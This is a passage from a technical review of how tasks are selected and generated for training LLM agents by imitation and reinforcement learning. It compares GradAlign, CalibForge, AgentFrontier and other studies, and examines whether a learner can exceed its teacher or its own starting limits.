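| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Those the teacher finished | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

Keeping only successful attempts more than halved the score. Pi and colleagues suggest that the model learns from failed attempts what errors look like and how to recover from them. But the unfiltered set was three times as large, and they found that scores rise with the amount of data. Size may not be the whole explanation, because a model trained on only the 139,841 trajectories from one of their two task sources scored 12.4%. Keeping only successes also removes every task the teacher failed, so the remaining tasks are easier on average. Training on a random subset of 83,448 unfiltered trajectories would have shown how much of the drop was due to size.

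If failed trajectories do little harm, wrong answers in Chen and colleagues' randomly selected set would not explain its lower scores, and difficulty becomes a more likely cause. However, the two kinds of task differ, because a failed command-line attempt can contain many sound steps with visible results, while a research trajectory that ends in the wrong answer teaches the learner to draw a false conclusion.

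Pi and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first on adapted mathematics and coding problems and then on the machine-written tasks. This approach scored 10.4%, compared with 13.0% for training on all the data mixed together. The difference is within the margin of error.

### Selecting by direction instead of difficulty

A pass rate measures whether a task can change the learner, but not whether the change is useful. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, select tasks by the direction of the change. They take a small set of trusted validation problems that resemble the target test and compute G, the average change in the model's parameters that would improve its results on them. For each candidate task i they compute the corresponding change gᵢ from 16 attempts. The task's score is

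sᵢ = cos(gᵢ, G),

which is 1 if the two changes point in exactly the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In the standard setting, the learner trains on the quarter of the candidates with the highest scores, and the program then recomputes everything for the updated learner.

Yang and colleagues compared this with random selection, with choosing tasks whose pass rate is nearest 50%, and with a method that looks for similar gradients within the training set. They used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and three pools chosen to make selection difficult. In the first, they replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips. In the second, only 12% of the problems were Countdown puzzles, the target kind. The third was a large collection of web questions, many of them too simple to teach much.

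| Selection | Half the rewards random | Few target problems | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 10.4% | 45.0% |
| Pass rate nearest 50% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 44.3% |
| Similarity within the training set | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| GradAlign | 44.4% | 34.0% | 47.1% |

Selecting problems by pass rate failed badly when some had random rewards. A problem scored by a coin flip looks like one the learner solves half the time, so corrupted problems made up over 80% of the selection. This pool is close to the worst case for the method, since a problem with an ordinary wrong answer key would have a pass rate near zero and the 50% rule would exclude it. A test that passes or fails at random would cause the same problem as the coin flips.

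On the web questions, choosing problems by pass rate worked slightly worse than choosing at random. But for most of these experiments, Yang and colleagues had already removed problems with pass rates below 20% or above 80%, so the result shows that narrowing a moderate band further didn't help. This is compatible with Bae and colleagues' finding that several moderate bands work about equally well.

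GradAlign also has an advantage over the other methods because it uses problems similar to the test. The wrong validation set would steer the learner towards the wrong skills. The method adds about 65% to the compute needed for training. All the experiments used single written answers, and making 16 attempts at every candidate would take far more compute for an agent.

### Other explanations for the gains

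Selected tasks often differ from unselected ones in more than difficulty. They may have longer solutions, cover more subjects or have better tests, and their solutions may come from a stronger teacher. Each comparison controls for some of these differences.

| Comparison | Source of tasks | Amount of data | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, random selection | Same pool | 12,000 trajectories each | Correctness of the random set not stated |
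| Chen and colleagues, existing datasets | Different | 25,600 rounds each | Correct in every set |
| *CalibForge*, four versions | Same clues | 1,300 tasks each | Same teacher, all pass the tests |
| *CalibForge*, reinforcement learning | Same clues | 1,024 tasks each | No teacher |
| Ivison and colleagues, thirteen datasets | Different | 500 steps each | No teacher |

Trajectory length doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues' data does better than TaskCraft, since their trajectories average 3.32 rounds and TaskCraft's average 3.38. Among the command-line collections, CalibForge's trajectories have fewer steps than CLI-Gym's (a median of 21 against 28) but the most reasoning text (a median of 5,300 tokens, against 4,000 for CLI-Gym). *CalibForge* doesn't give lengths for its four versions. If the teacher reasoned at greater length on the calibrated tasks, the learner had more text to imitate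 from about the same number of trajectories.

The content of a trajectory matters as well as its length. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) argues that a trajectory is effective training data when the agent visibly inspects its surroundings, acts, checks the effect and adapts. In its experiments, excluding the inspection steps from the training targets sharply reduced the learner's performance. Harder tasks may help because they force the teacher to work this way. If so, a developer could also select for the behaviour directly.

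Task variety could explain some of CalibForge's lead over other collections, which are often dominated by one kind of task. System administration makes up 74.6% of SETA's tasks, while CalibForge's largest category is 25.5%. Variety is less likely to explain the differences among the four versions, which started from the same clues, although the authoring agent could change a task's direction while revising it. The thirteen-dataset comparison gives little support to variety as the main factor, since SWE-Smith is 95% software engineering and did as well as or better than several more balanced collections.

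The evidence that better tests help is stronger. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to inspect their own tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving the answer away. After another round of repairs, the same learner scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite instead of 59.8%, and 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 instead of 27.3%. The repairs did not target a difficulty level, but closing shortcuts also makes tasks harder, so the effects of better tests and greater difficulty are hard to separate. CalibForge's revisions probably combine both.

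All four versions of CalibForge used the same teacher, so a stronger teacher can't explain the differences between them. Reinforcement learning can also work without a stronger model at any stage. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write, inspect and repair 3,100 tasks, then trained the same model on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 27.3%, matching the result of training on unrepaired tasks written by a much stronger model. The researchers suggest that building a task can be easier than solving it.

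### Tool habits and reasoning

An agent can score higher because it reasons better or because it has learned to work with its tools. Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on working habits. In one task, the agent has to write a search pattern and save it to a file. The smaller CalibForge-trained model failed all three runs because it kept testing patterns and ran out of time without saving one. In another task, the agent has to recover records from a damaged database log. Both trained models failed every run because they opened the database before copying the log, which deleted the log.

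The untrained models used their tools poorly. Access to tools raised Qwen3-30B's score on Humanity's Last Exam only from 9.2% to 10.2%. After training on any of the four datasets that Chen and colleagues compared, it scored between 19.6% and 25.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, training on Endless Terminals alone raised the older Qwen3-30B from 2.9% to 21.3%, while no dataset added more than 3.2 points to Qwen3.5-35B, which started at 41.2%. The gains were large, appeared with almost any agent data, and shrank when the model was already a capable agent, so they look mostly like learned habits of tool use.

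The extra gain from selection is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues attribute it to better use of tools and deeper reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-30B took about as many rounds after training on their data as after training on the other datasets (4.57, against 4.21 to 4.74), so more frequent tool calls don't explain its higher score. They also report higher accuracy on the questions where it used each tool, but the gains were similar for all four tools, as one would expect if the model had become better at the questions in general.

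Ivison and colleagues give a clearer example of a habit that can be mistaken for reasoning. With a terminal available, Qwen3.5-9B scored 72.2% on two years of AIME mathematics problems before training and 93.3% afterwards, although it had trained only on command-line tasks. They observed that the trained model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. They report that the untrained model scored 67.5% without a terminal, but give no such score for the trained model. Chen and colleagues also tested their trained models only with tools, so neither experiment shows how much better the trained models reason without tools.

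## The ceiling set by the strongest solver in the pipeline

A solver-gap pipeline keeps a task only if its strong solver completes it. In the work of Chen and colleagues and in CalibForge, the learner then imitates the strong solver's successful attempts, so the training set contains only tasks that the strong solver completed and solutions that it wrote. Chen and colleagues criticise other methods on similar grounds, arguing that data a model generates for itself tends to stay within its "own expressive ceiling". Adding a stronger solver raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it.

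### A limit on the tasks, not on the score

The limit on task difficulty is gradual. If the strong solver's pass rate on a task is 10%, it has a 27% chance of completing the task at least once in three attempts. At a pass rate of 1% the chance is 3%, and at zero the task is never accepted. Past a certain point, making candidate tasks harder only lowers the share that is accepted, because the strong solver must still be able to complete them sometimes.

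The learner's score has no such limit, partly because the training set leaves out the teacher's failures. On a sample of 1,000 candidates, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 29.5% on its first attempt and 40.0% within three. A learner that reproduced the successful attempts every time would score 40.0% on its first attempt, 10.5 points above its teacher, without solving anything the teacher can't.

A learner can also combine skills more reliably than its teacher. Suppose a task needs two skills and the teacher gets each right 60% of the time, so it completes the task 36% of the time. If imitating only the teacher's successes brings the learner to 80% on each skill, the learner will complete the task 64% of the time. The learner may also know things from its own pre-training that the teacher doesn't.

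A learner that outscores its teacher on a benchmark may only be more consistent on tasks the teacher can also solve. Success on tasks that the teacher fails over many attempts would be better evidence that the learner has exceeded the teacher's abilities.

### AgentFrontier's model and DeepSeek-V3.1

Chen and colleagues report scores for their strong solver and their best learner, Qwen3-30B, on the same four tests. All scores in the table are with tools.

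| Test | Learner, untrained | Trajectories only | Continued pre-training and trajectories | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.2% | 25.7% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| ZPD Exam | 47.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| R-Bench | 55.1% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| xBench-ScienceQA | 40.0% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 55.0% |

Training closed 94% of the gap between the learner and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Humanity's Last Exam and 91% on R-Bench, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the learner.

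But the learner does not clearly outperform its teacher. It leads by three questions out of 1,024 on the ZPD Exam and by six out of 100 on xBench-ScienceQA, where the standard error of the difference is about seven questions. The teacher leads on the other two tests, also by margins small enough to be chance. The teacher's score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from an official report rather than Chen and colleagues' own run, so the tools and judging may have differed.

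After imitation alone, the learner scored below its teacher on all four tests. It matched the teacher only with continued pre-training, which used a million condensed chunks of text and 20 million question-answer pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not have to solve any of these questions, and the documents may contain facts it lacks. The solver-gap ceiling therefore doesn't apply to the data that produced the last few points.

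One would expect these scores if training mainly passes on the strong solver's abilities. They don't prove it, because Chen and colleagues trained on only one number of trajectories from one teacher. If the ceiling is real, more trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.1 should stop helping at about this level, and using a different teacher should change that level.

### CalibForge's models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

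*CalibForge* gives no Terminal-Bench score for its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and doesn't specify the version. The version matters because DeepSeek (2026) replaced the preview with a much better model in August and kept the same API name. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of the developer's model card, lists scores for both versions. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) has independent results from Terminus 2, a harness that gives the model a single terminal.

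| Model | Model card | Vals AI, with Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, preview | 72.1% | 50.2% (listed as "DeepSeek V4") |
| V4-Pro, August version | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| V4-Flash, preview | 61.8% | not listed |
| V4-Flash, July version | 82.7% | 67.0% |

CalibForge's two learners scored 31.8% and 47.6%. The better one is 24 points below the model card's score for the preview version of its teacher and 40 points below the score for the August version. Vals AI's figures would put it within 3 to 7 points of the teacher, but they are a poorer match because CalibForge's harness, which has a shell, a file editor and a command to finish, follows the design of DeepSeek's own. The teacher would probably score somewhat lower in CalibForge's harness than on the card, since the August result used maximum reasoning effort and CalibForge used the next level down. Running the teacher in that harness would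 measure the gap directly.

The learners are therefore probably much weaker than their teacher, and the tasks are also well within its limits. In the comparison of four versions, the teacher passed about 98% of its attempts at the contrastive tasks, but even by the model card's figures, its preview version fails more than a quarter of Terminal-Bench. The contrastive rule allows tasks this easy for the teacher because the authoring agent can stop as soon as the weak solver has failed once, so the weak solver influences task difficulty in CalibForge more than the strong solver does.

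Which solver is stronger also depends on the harness. Both the card and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the preview models, place Flash behind Pro on command-line tasks. But with Terminus 2, the July version of Flash scored 12 points higher than the August version of Pro.

### What the ZPD Exam can measure

On the ZPD Exam, the learner and its teacher both scored about 93%. DeepSeek-R1 with tools had to answer every question correctly three times out of three, so a perfect score only shows that a model can match what DeepSeek-R1 with tools can already do. The exam can't measure whether a model is capable of much harder research. Such a model could even lose points for a correct answer if DeepSeek-R1 had made the same mistake in the answer key and in its attempts.

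The results suggest the exam favours models that resemble DeepSeek's. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model without tools, but with tools it scored 75.0%, compared with 77.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 86.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the learner that had imitated it scored above 90% in this comparison. Some of the other models may have been less used to these tools.

The exam also barely separates training datasets. Each learner's scores after training on the four datasets Chen and colleagues compared were within five points of one another. After training on TaskCraft, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on the exam, higher than GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet with tools, but scored only 14.6% on Humanity's Last Exam.

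The tool records help explain this. After training on AgentFrontier trajectories, Qwen3-30B made about 2.9 tool calls per exam question, and 94% of them were Google Scholar searches or page visits. It ran code about 0.04 times per question, compared with 0.63 on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam seems mainly to test whether an agent can find a recent paper and pick out a detail, a skill that almost any agent data can teach.

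Chen and colleagues interpret scores between 20% and 60% as a sign of a "reasoning bottleneck", in which a model has tools but can't plan with them or combine what they return. The untrained Qwen3-30B scored 47.2%, but training on any of four quite different datasets raised its score above 86%, so its main problem was more likely unfamiliarity with the tools.

The paper suggests that developers can regenerate the exam as models improve, making it a "living benchmark". This would deal with saturation, but it requires papers that the new models haven't seen in training, kept separate from the training documents, and a stronger model to replace DeepSeek-R1. That model must fail each question from memory and solve it reliably with tools, so the new exam would have the same kind of ceiling at a higher level. Scores on the old and new versions would not be comparable. Measuring ability beyond the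 strongest available solver would require answers from another source, such as human experts or programs that check a solution directly.

### The same learner on held-out training tasks

The model that scored 91.4% on the exam solved 21.7% of 300 held-out tasks from the AgentFrontier data on the first attempt and 40.7% within eight attempts. Much of the difference comes from how questions were selected for the two sets. If the strong solver's pass rate on a question is s, the question passes the strong-solver part of the exam's selection test with probability s³ and the strong-solver part of the training filter with probability 1 − (1 − s)³.

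| Strong solver's pass rate | Admitted to the exam | Admitted to the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

The exam consists mostly of questions that its strong solver almost always gets right, whereas the training set has many that its strong solver gets right only occasionally. The training filter also uses a more capable strong solver, so the hardest training tasks are harder still.

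Chen and colleagues don't give the teacher's score on the 300 tasks, but their results on the 1,000 candidates allow an estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeds on 29.5% of single attempts. A fourth attempt solved another 3.2% of the candidates, all of which it had failed three times, so the remaining 26.3 points come from the 40.0% it had already solved. On a fresh attempt at an accepted task, its chance of success is therefore

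(29.5 − 3.2) / 40.0 ≈ 66%.

On this estimate, the teacher would solve more of the held-out tasks in one attempt than the learner does in eight. The comparison favours the teacher, because the filter kept tasks the teacher had already solved. An equally able model with different strengths would also score below 66%. If the 300 tasks came from the pool before filtering, the teacher would score about 29.5% on the first attempt and 48.9% within eight, much closer to the learner's scores. Either way, the learner is behind its teacher on the pipeline's own tasks, and the exam doesn't show this gap.

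### The tasks that the strong solver failed

Chen and colleagues randomly chose 200 tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed three times and had three graduate students in each field diagnose the failures.

| Cause of failure | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question or the answer key was defective | 21 | 10.5% |
| The agent had a sound plan but carried it out badly | 142 | 71.0% |
| The agent had no workable plan | 37 | 18.5% |

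One execution failure involved a question about how far apart certain methyl groups must be to avoid colliding in coiled coils, where helical parts of a protein wind around each other. The agent found a range of 3.6 to 3.8 ångströms for the amino acid valine in a relevant paper and answered 3.6, but the answer key lists more than 5.5. Chen and colleagues blame the agent for not considering a different biological context that the same paper discusses. But the question doesn't mention that context, so it is arguably ambiguous. If the reviewers were often this lenient towards the questions, the true share of defective tasks is above 10.5%.

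Even so, most of the tasks above the pipeline's ceiling seem to be sound. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to solve 600 of 1,000 candidates after three attempts. If 89.5% of these are sound, the pipeline sets aside about 540 sound tasks for every 400 it accepts.

Many of these tasks are only slightly too hard. A model that has the right plan but makes a mistake carrying it out may succeed on another try, and five further attempts solved 89 of the 600. The planning failures are more likely to be tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 can't do at all.

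The rejected tasks would also be a good test of whether a learner has surpassed its teacher. The teacher solves about 5% of them in one fresh attempt (3.2 / 60) and 15% within five (8.9 / 60), so a learner that clearly exceeded these rates would be solving tasks its teacher mostly can't. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

### Stronger teachers and weaker learners

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* describes an experiment in which better teachers did not produce better learners, as they should have if the learners were close to their teachers' limits. The researchers turned Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks and collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers, all of which had solved the same tasks in the same harness. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's set and tested them on Terminal-Bench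 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest learners, while the best learners came from the weakest teacher. No learner came near its teacher's score. The larger learner reached about half of DeepSeek-V3.2's score and less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 15,300 trajectories, Qwen3-32B rose to 24.3%, still far below every teacher in the table. These learners were limited by how much they could learn from the trajectories, long before the teacher's ability became the limit.

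The researchers attribute the pattern to how often a teacher looks before it acts. They measure this with the targeted observation ratio, which is the share of a teacher's actions that follow an inspection of the file or directory concerned:

TOR = (actions with an earlier, relevant inspection) / (all actions).

An agent that changes four files after reading only one of them has a ratio of 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2's ratio was 13.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's was 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the tasks in a few direct steps, so its trajectories contained few examples of inspecting the machine's state for a learner to imitate.

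Longer trajectories don't explain the result. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had several successful attempts at the same hard task, Qwen3-32B scored 12.7% after training on the longest and 13.9% after training on the shortest. Practice in recovering from errors doesn't explain it either, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was still the best teacher on 1,700 tasks where no teacher's trajectory contained an error message.

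The evidence for the ratio itself is more direct but rests on smaller effects. Excluding the relevant inspections from what Qwen3-32B had to predict lowered its score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while excluding the same number of other inspections lowered it only to 19.7%. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, scores were 14.6% with high-ratio trajectories and 11.8% with low-ratio ones. On a benchmark of about 90 tasks, each of these differences amounts to only two or three tasks.

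The experiment used only tasks that all four teachers could solve. This excluded the tasks that only a stronger solver can complete, which are its main advantage, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model is better as the strong solver for selecting tasks. A developer could use the strongest available model to show that a task is solvable and take the trajectories from a model whose working is easier to follow, but the second model will have no successful trajectories for tasks that only the strongest can solve.

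The strongest solver's failed attempts may still be useful for training. Qwen3-32B reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed, slightly more than it did with 8,100 successes from Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-8B reached only 3.5% with the same failed trajectories. A large enough model can therefore learn from attempts at tasks above the pipeline's ceiling, at least at the command line, so Chen and colleagues' practice of keeping rejected tasks out of training may be too cautious.

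### Upgrading the strong solver

The most direct test of the ceiling would be to upgrade the strong solver, rebuild the dataset and train the same learner again. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *CalibForge* reports this test. The nearest evidence is that yield rose from 24.0% to 33.1% when DeepSeek-V3.1 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the strong solver, so the pipeline kept about 9 of every 76 tasks it would otherwise have rejected.

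New models have since raised the ceiling much further. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strong solver from 2025, scored 29.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The model card that Unsloth reproduces gives 60.0% with tools for the August version of V4-Pro and 37.8% without tools for the July version of V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family. Even allowing for differences in how the tests were run, a small model from 2026 now does about as well without tools as DeepSeek-V3.1 did with search, a browser and Python. If V4-Flash became the weak solver, the pipeline would probably reject many of the tasks in the AgentFrontier training set as too easy.

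The July version of V4-Flash also outscores the preview of V4-Pro on command-line tasks, by 10.6 points on the model card. If CalibForge built its tasks with the preview models, an up-to-date weak solver would be stronger than the strong solver that set their ceiling. Running the new solvers on the old tasks would show which have become too easy. To replace those with harder ones, the developer would have to start again with new candidates or go back to the sound tasks that the old strong solver failed.

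## Whether training on frontier tasks can take a model past its starting limits

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the limit set by a pipeline's strongest solver. The model trains on its own successful attempts, and a good set of tests will accept a correct solution even if no existing model could have written it. The model's starting ability still limits it, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a task on which every attempt fails.

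Practice on other tasks could still make such a task learnable. Suppose the model's pass rate on a hard task is 0.1%, so a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier tasks raises the pass rate to 2%, that chance becomes 15%, and the model can begin to train on the hard task itself. By repeating this, it could learn tasks far beyond its initial ability. Researchers disagree about whether this happens or whether training only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

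### The large-k test

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can take a model past its starting limits by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. With that many attempts, even a rare solution should turn up. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original however many attempts both get.

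In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the untrained models caught up with the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts before training than after it. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

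Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If after training it solves 70 of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other 30, its pass@1 rises to 42% but its pass@256 falls to 70%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. These results suggest that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a teacher, while reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable at what it can already do.

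The test has several weaknesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The untrained model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. These samples are tiny. The programming results are more reassuring because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

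Failing a finite number of attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a task. A model that fails 256 times may still have a pass rate of about 1%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution. The line between a new ability and a more reliable old one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. For an agent doing real work, going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two would in practice be a new ability.

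The choice of training tasks may matter most. Many of the mathematics models were trained on GSM8K and the MATH training set, which contain many problems that the models could solve before this training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training, or training in which a model acts in an environment over many turns, would give a different result.

### The Interplay study

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they controlled all the data the models had seen. A program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, computes every value, and turns the graph into a story about a setting such as a zoo or a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

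| Operations | Place in the experiment | Model before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Covered in pre-training | Solves nearly all problems within 128 attempts |
| 11–14 | The "edge of competence" | Solves some within 128 attempts |
| 15–20 | Well beyond pre-training | Solves almost none |

The program has the whole graph, so it can check each step of a solution. An attempt counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, which largely ruled out lucky guesses.

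Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the learner on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. Training on any of these ranges raised pass@1 on problems with 2–10 operations, but not pass@128. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15–20 operations. The learner had never been trained on the longer problems and could solve almost none of them before GRPO. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. The learner's rewards soon levelled off when it trained on problems with 7–10 or 17–20 operations.

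Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pre-training has left room for improvement and the training tasks lie at the edge of its competence. They argue that Yue and colleagues saw no such gains because pre-training already covers standard mathematics and programming well. This explains only part of the disagreement. Pass@128 could hardly rise on the easy arithmetic problems because it was already near 100%, but Yue and colleagues saw pass@k fall on benchmarks where it still had room to rise.

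A second experiment tested what the model must know before reinforcement learning. Pre-training included problems of up to 20 operations in one story setting, but only 2-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, it learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine simple skills into long solutions only when pre-training had supplied those skills.

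Zhang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning alone with a mixture in which the model first learned to predict written solutions to problems with 11–14 operations. With the same compute, the mixture scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems. This supports the common practice of starting with imitation, which can teach the basic skills that reinforcement learning then combines.

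The study used tiny models and one kind of problem, with a difficulty scale that real tasks lack. It also defined the edge of competence by the learner's own pass@128, which Chen and colleagues' filter doesn't measure.

### Getting a first success with a few worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make unsolved tasks usable by giving the learner a little help from a teacher. Each of three rounds has the same steps:

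1. The learner makes 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 mathematics problems, in three separate runs. The problems it solves only after 32 attempts form the "Frontier" group, and those it doesn't solve within 256 form the "Beyond" group.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20–43 problems from these two groups, chosen from the easier end of each, and the learner imitates them.
3. The learner trains with GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes the Beyond problems and usually enough solvable ones to provide useful comparisons.

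The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Learner | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

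On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Results varied widely between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 14 points without any worked solutions, a result that doesn't fit the claim that this kind of training never widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a learner couldn't solve a test problem before training, and report that the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. They also count 38 problems that a learner could solve before training but not after. The starting count looks too high for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It includes 86 unsolved problems for that model, but the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

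The experiment has no control that shows where the gain came from. No learner imitated the worked solutions without reinforcement learning afterwards, and none combined ordinary reinforcement learning with solutions to randomly chosen problems. Since Yue and colleagues found that imitation alone raises pass@k, much of the gain may have come from the teacher, although each learner saw only 60 to 103 solutions in total.

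Some of the learners also started from surprisingly low scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. A limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could cause such scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

### Hints and stepping stones

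Giving the learner part of a solution can also produce a first success. In reverse curriculum learning, which Cai and colleagues mention as a related method, the learner starts near the end of a worked solution and finishes it. As it improves, it starts from progressively earlier points. A learner that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts, but it succeeds in 25% of attempts if it is given the first eight steps.

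Hints require a correct solution, which usually comes from a person or a stronger model. Tasks built by extending a solution, like the command-line tasks of Li and colleagues, already have one. A developer could use parts of it as hints even when no model can solve the task from scratch.

Stepping stones are complete tasks of intermediate difficulty. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang et al., 2026) used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini writes variants of problems that the learner solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. In one variant, the learner must count the zeros at the end of 100! in base 12 instead of base 10, which requires counting factors of both 2 and 3. The learner trains on the 300 variants whose solve rates are closest to half, and those it now mostly solves become the starting points for the next round.

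| Training | Pass@1 on AIME 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Imitation of solutions to older AIME problems | 9.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the same problems | 11.5% |
| The same, then 5,000 ordinary variants written in advance | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then the 6,000 stepping-stone problems in random order | 14.4% |
| Imitation, then the same 6,000 problems in their original order | 16.5% |

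The last two rows use the same problems and number of training steps, so the order seems to have added about 2 points. With only 60 test problems and one training run for each order, this is only suggestive. Small steps from nearly mastered problems worked better than variants of the hardest problems the learner could solve. When Bao and colleagues started from problems the learner solved in only 1 to 7 of 16 attempts, it reached just 11.4%.

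Bao and colleagues also report progress on 499 older AIME problems that the learner had failed in all 16 attempts after imitation. After the curriculum, which never used these problems as starting points, the learner solved them 5.3% of the time. But the imitation stage had included worked solutions to nearly all the older problems, so the learner had already seen most of the 499. Some were probably also solvable before the curriculum, with a pass rate too low to show up in 16 attempts.

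The learner never sees GPT-5-mini's reasoning during the curriculum, but the method still depends on this stronger model for its answer keys. Bao and colleagues report only pass@1, so their results don't show whether the trained learner can solve problems that it couldn't have solved in several hundred attempts before training.

### Tasks that come with their answers

Developers can avoid relying on a stronger solver if they know the answer from the way they made the task. There are several ways to do this:

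- **Procedural puzzles.** The generator computes the answer, as in the Interplay study and Frontier Learning.
- **Problems built backwards.** The author picks the answer first. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but finding them from their product is hard.
- **Planted software bugs.** A program damages working code until some of its tests fail. The original code proves that a repair exists.
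- **Machine-checked proofs.** A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof. It can recognise a correct proof even if nobody knew one beforehand, but it can't say in advance whether the statement has a proof.

None of these guarantees a useful difficulty. Whoever writes the prime-number problem knows the factors, but no model could find them if the primes were large enough. Developers still have to measure the learner's own pass rate. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model proposes optimisation problems, external software verifies them, and the method drops those that the learner solves in all eight attempts or in none.

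For agents, the approach works best when a program can set up the situation and inspect the result.

| Agent task | Where the answer comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a planted bug | The code before the damage, and its tests | The tests may accept a bad repair |
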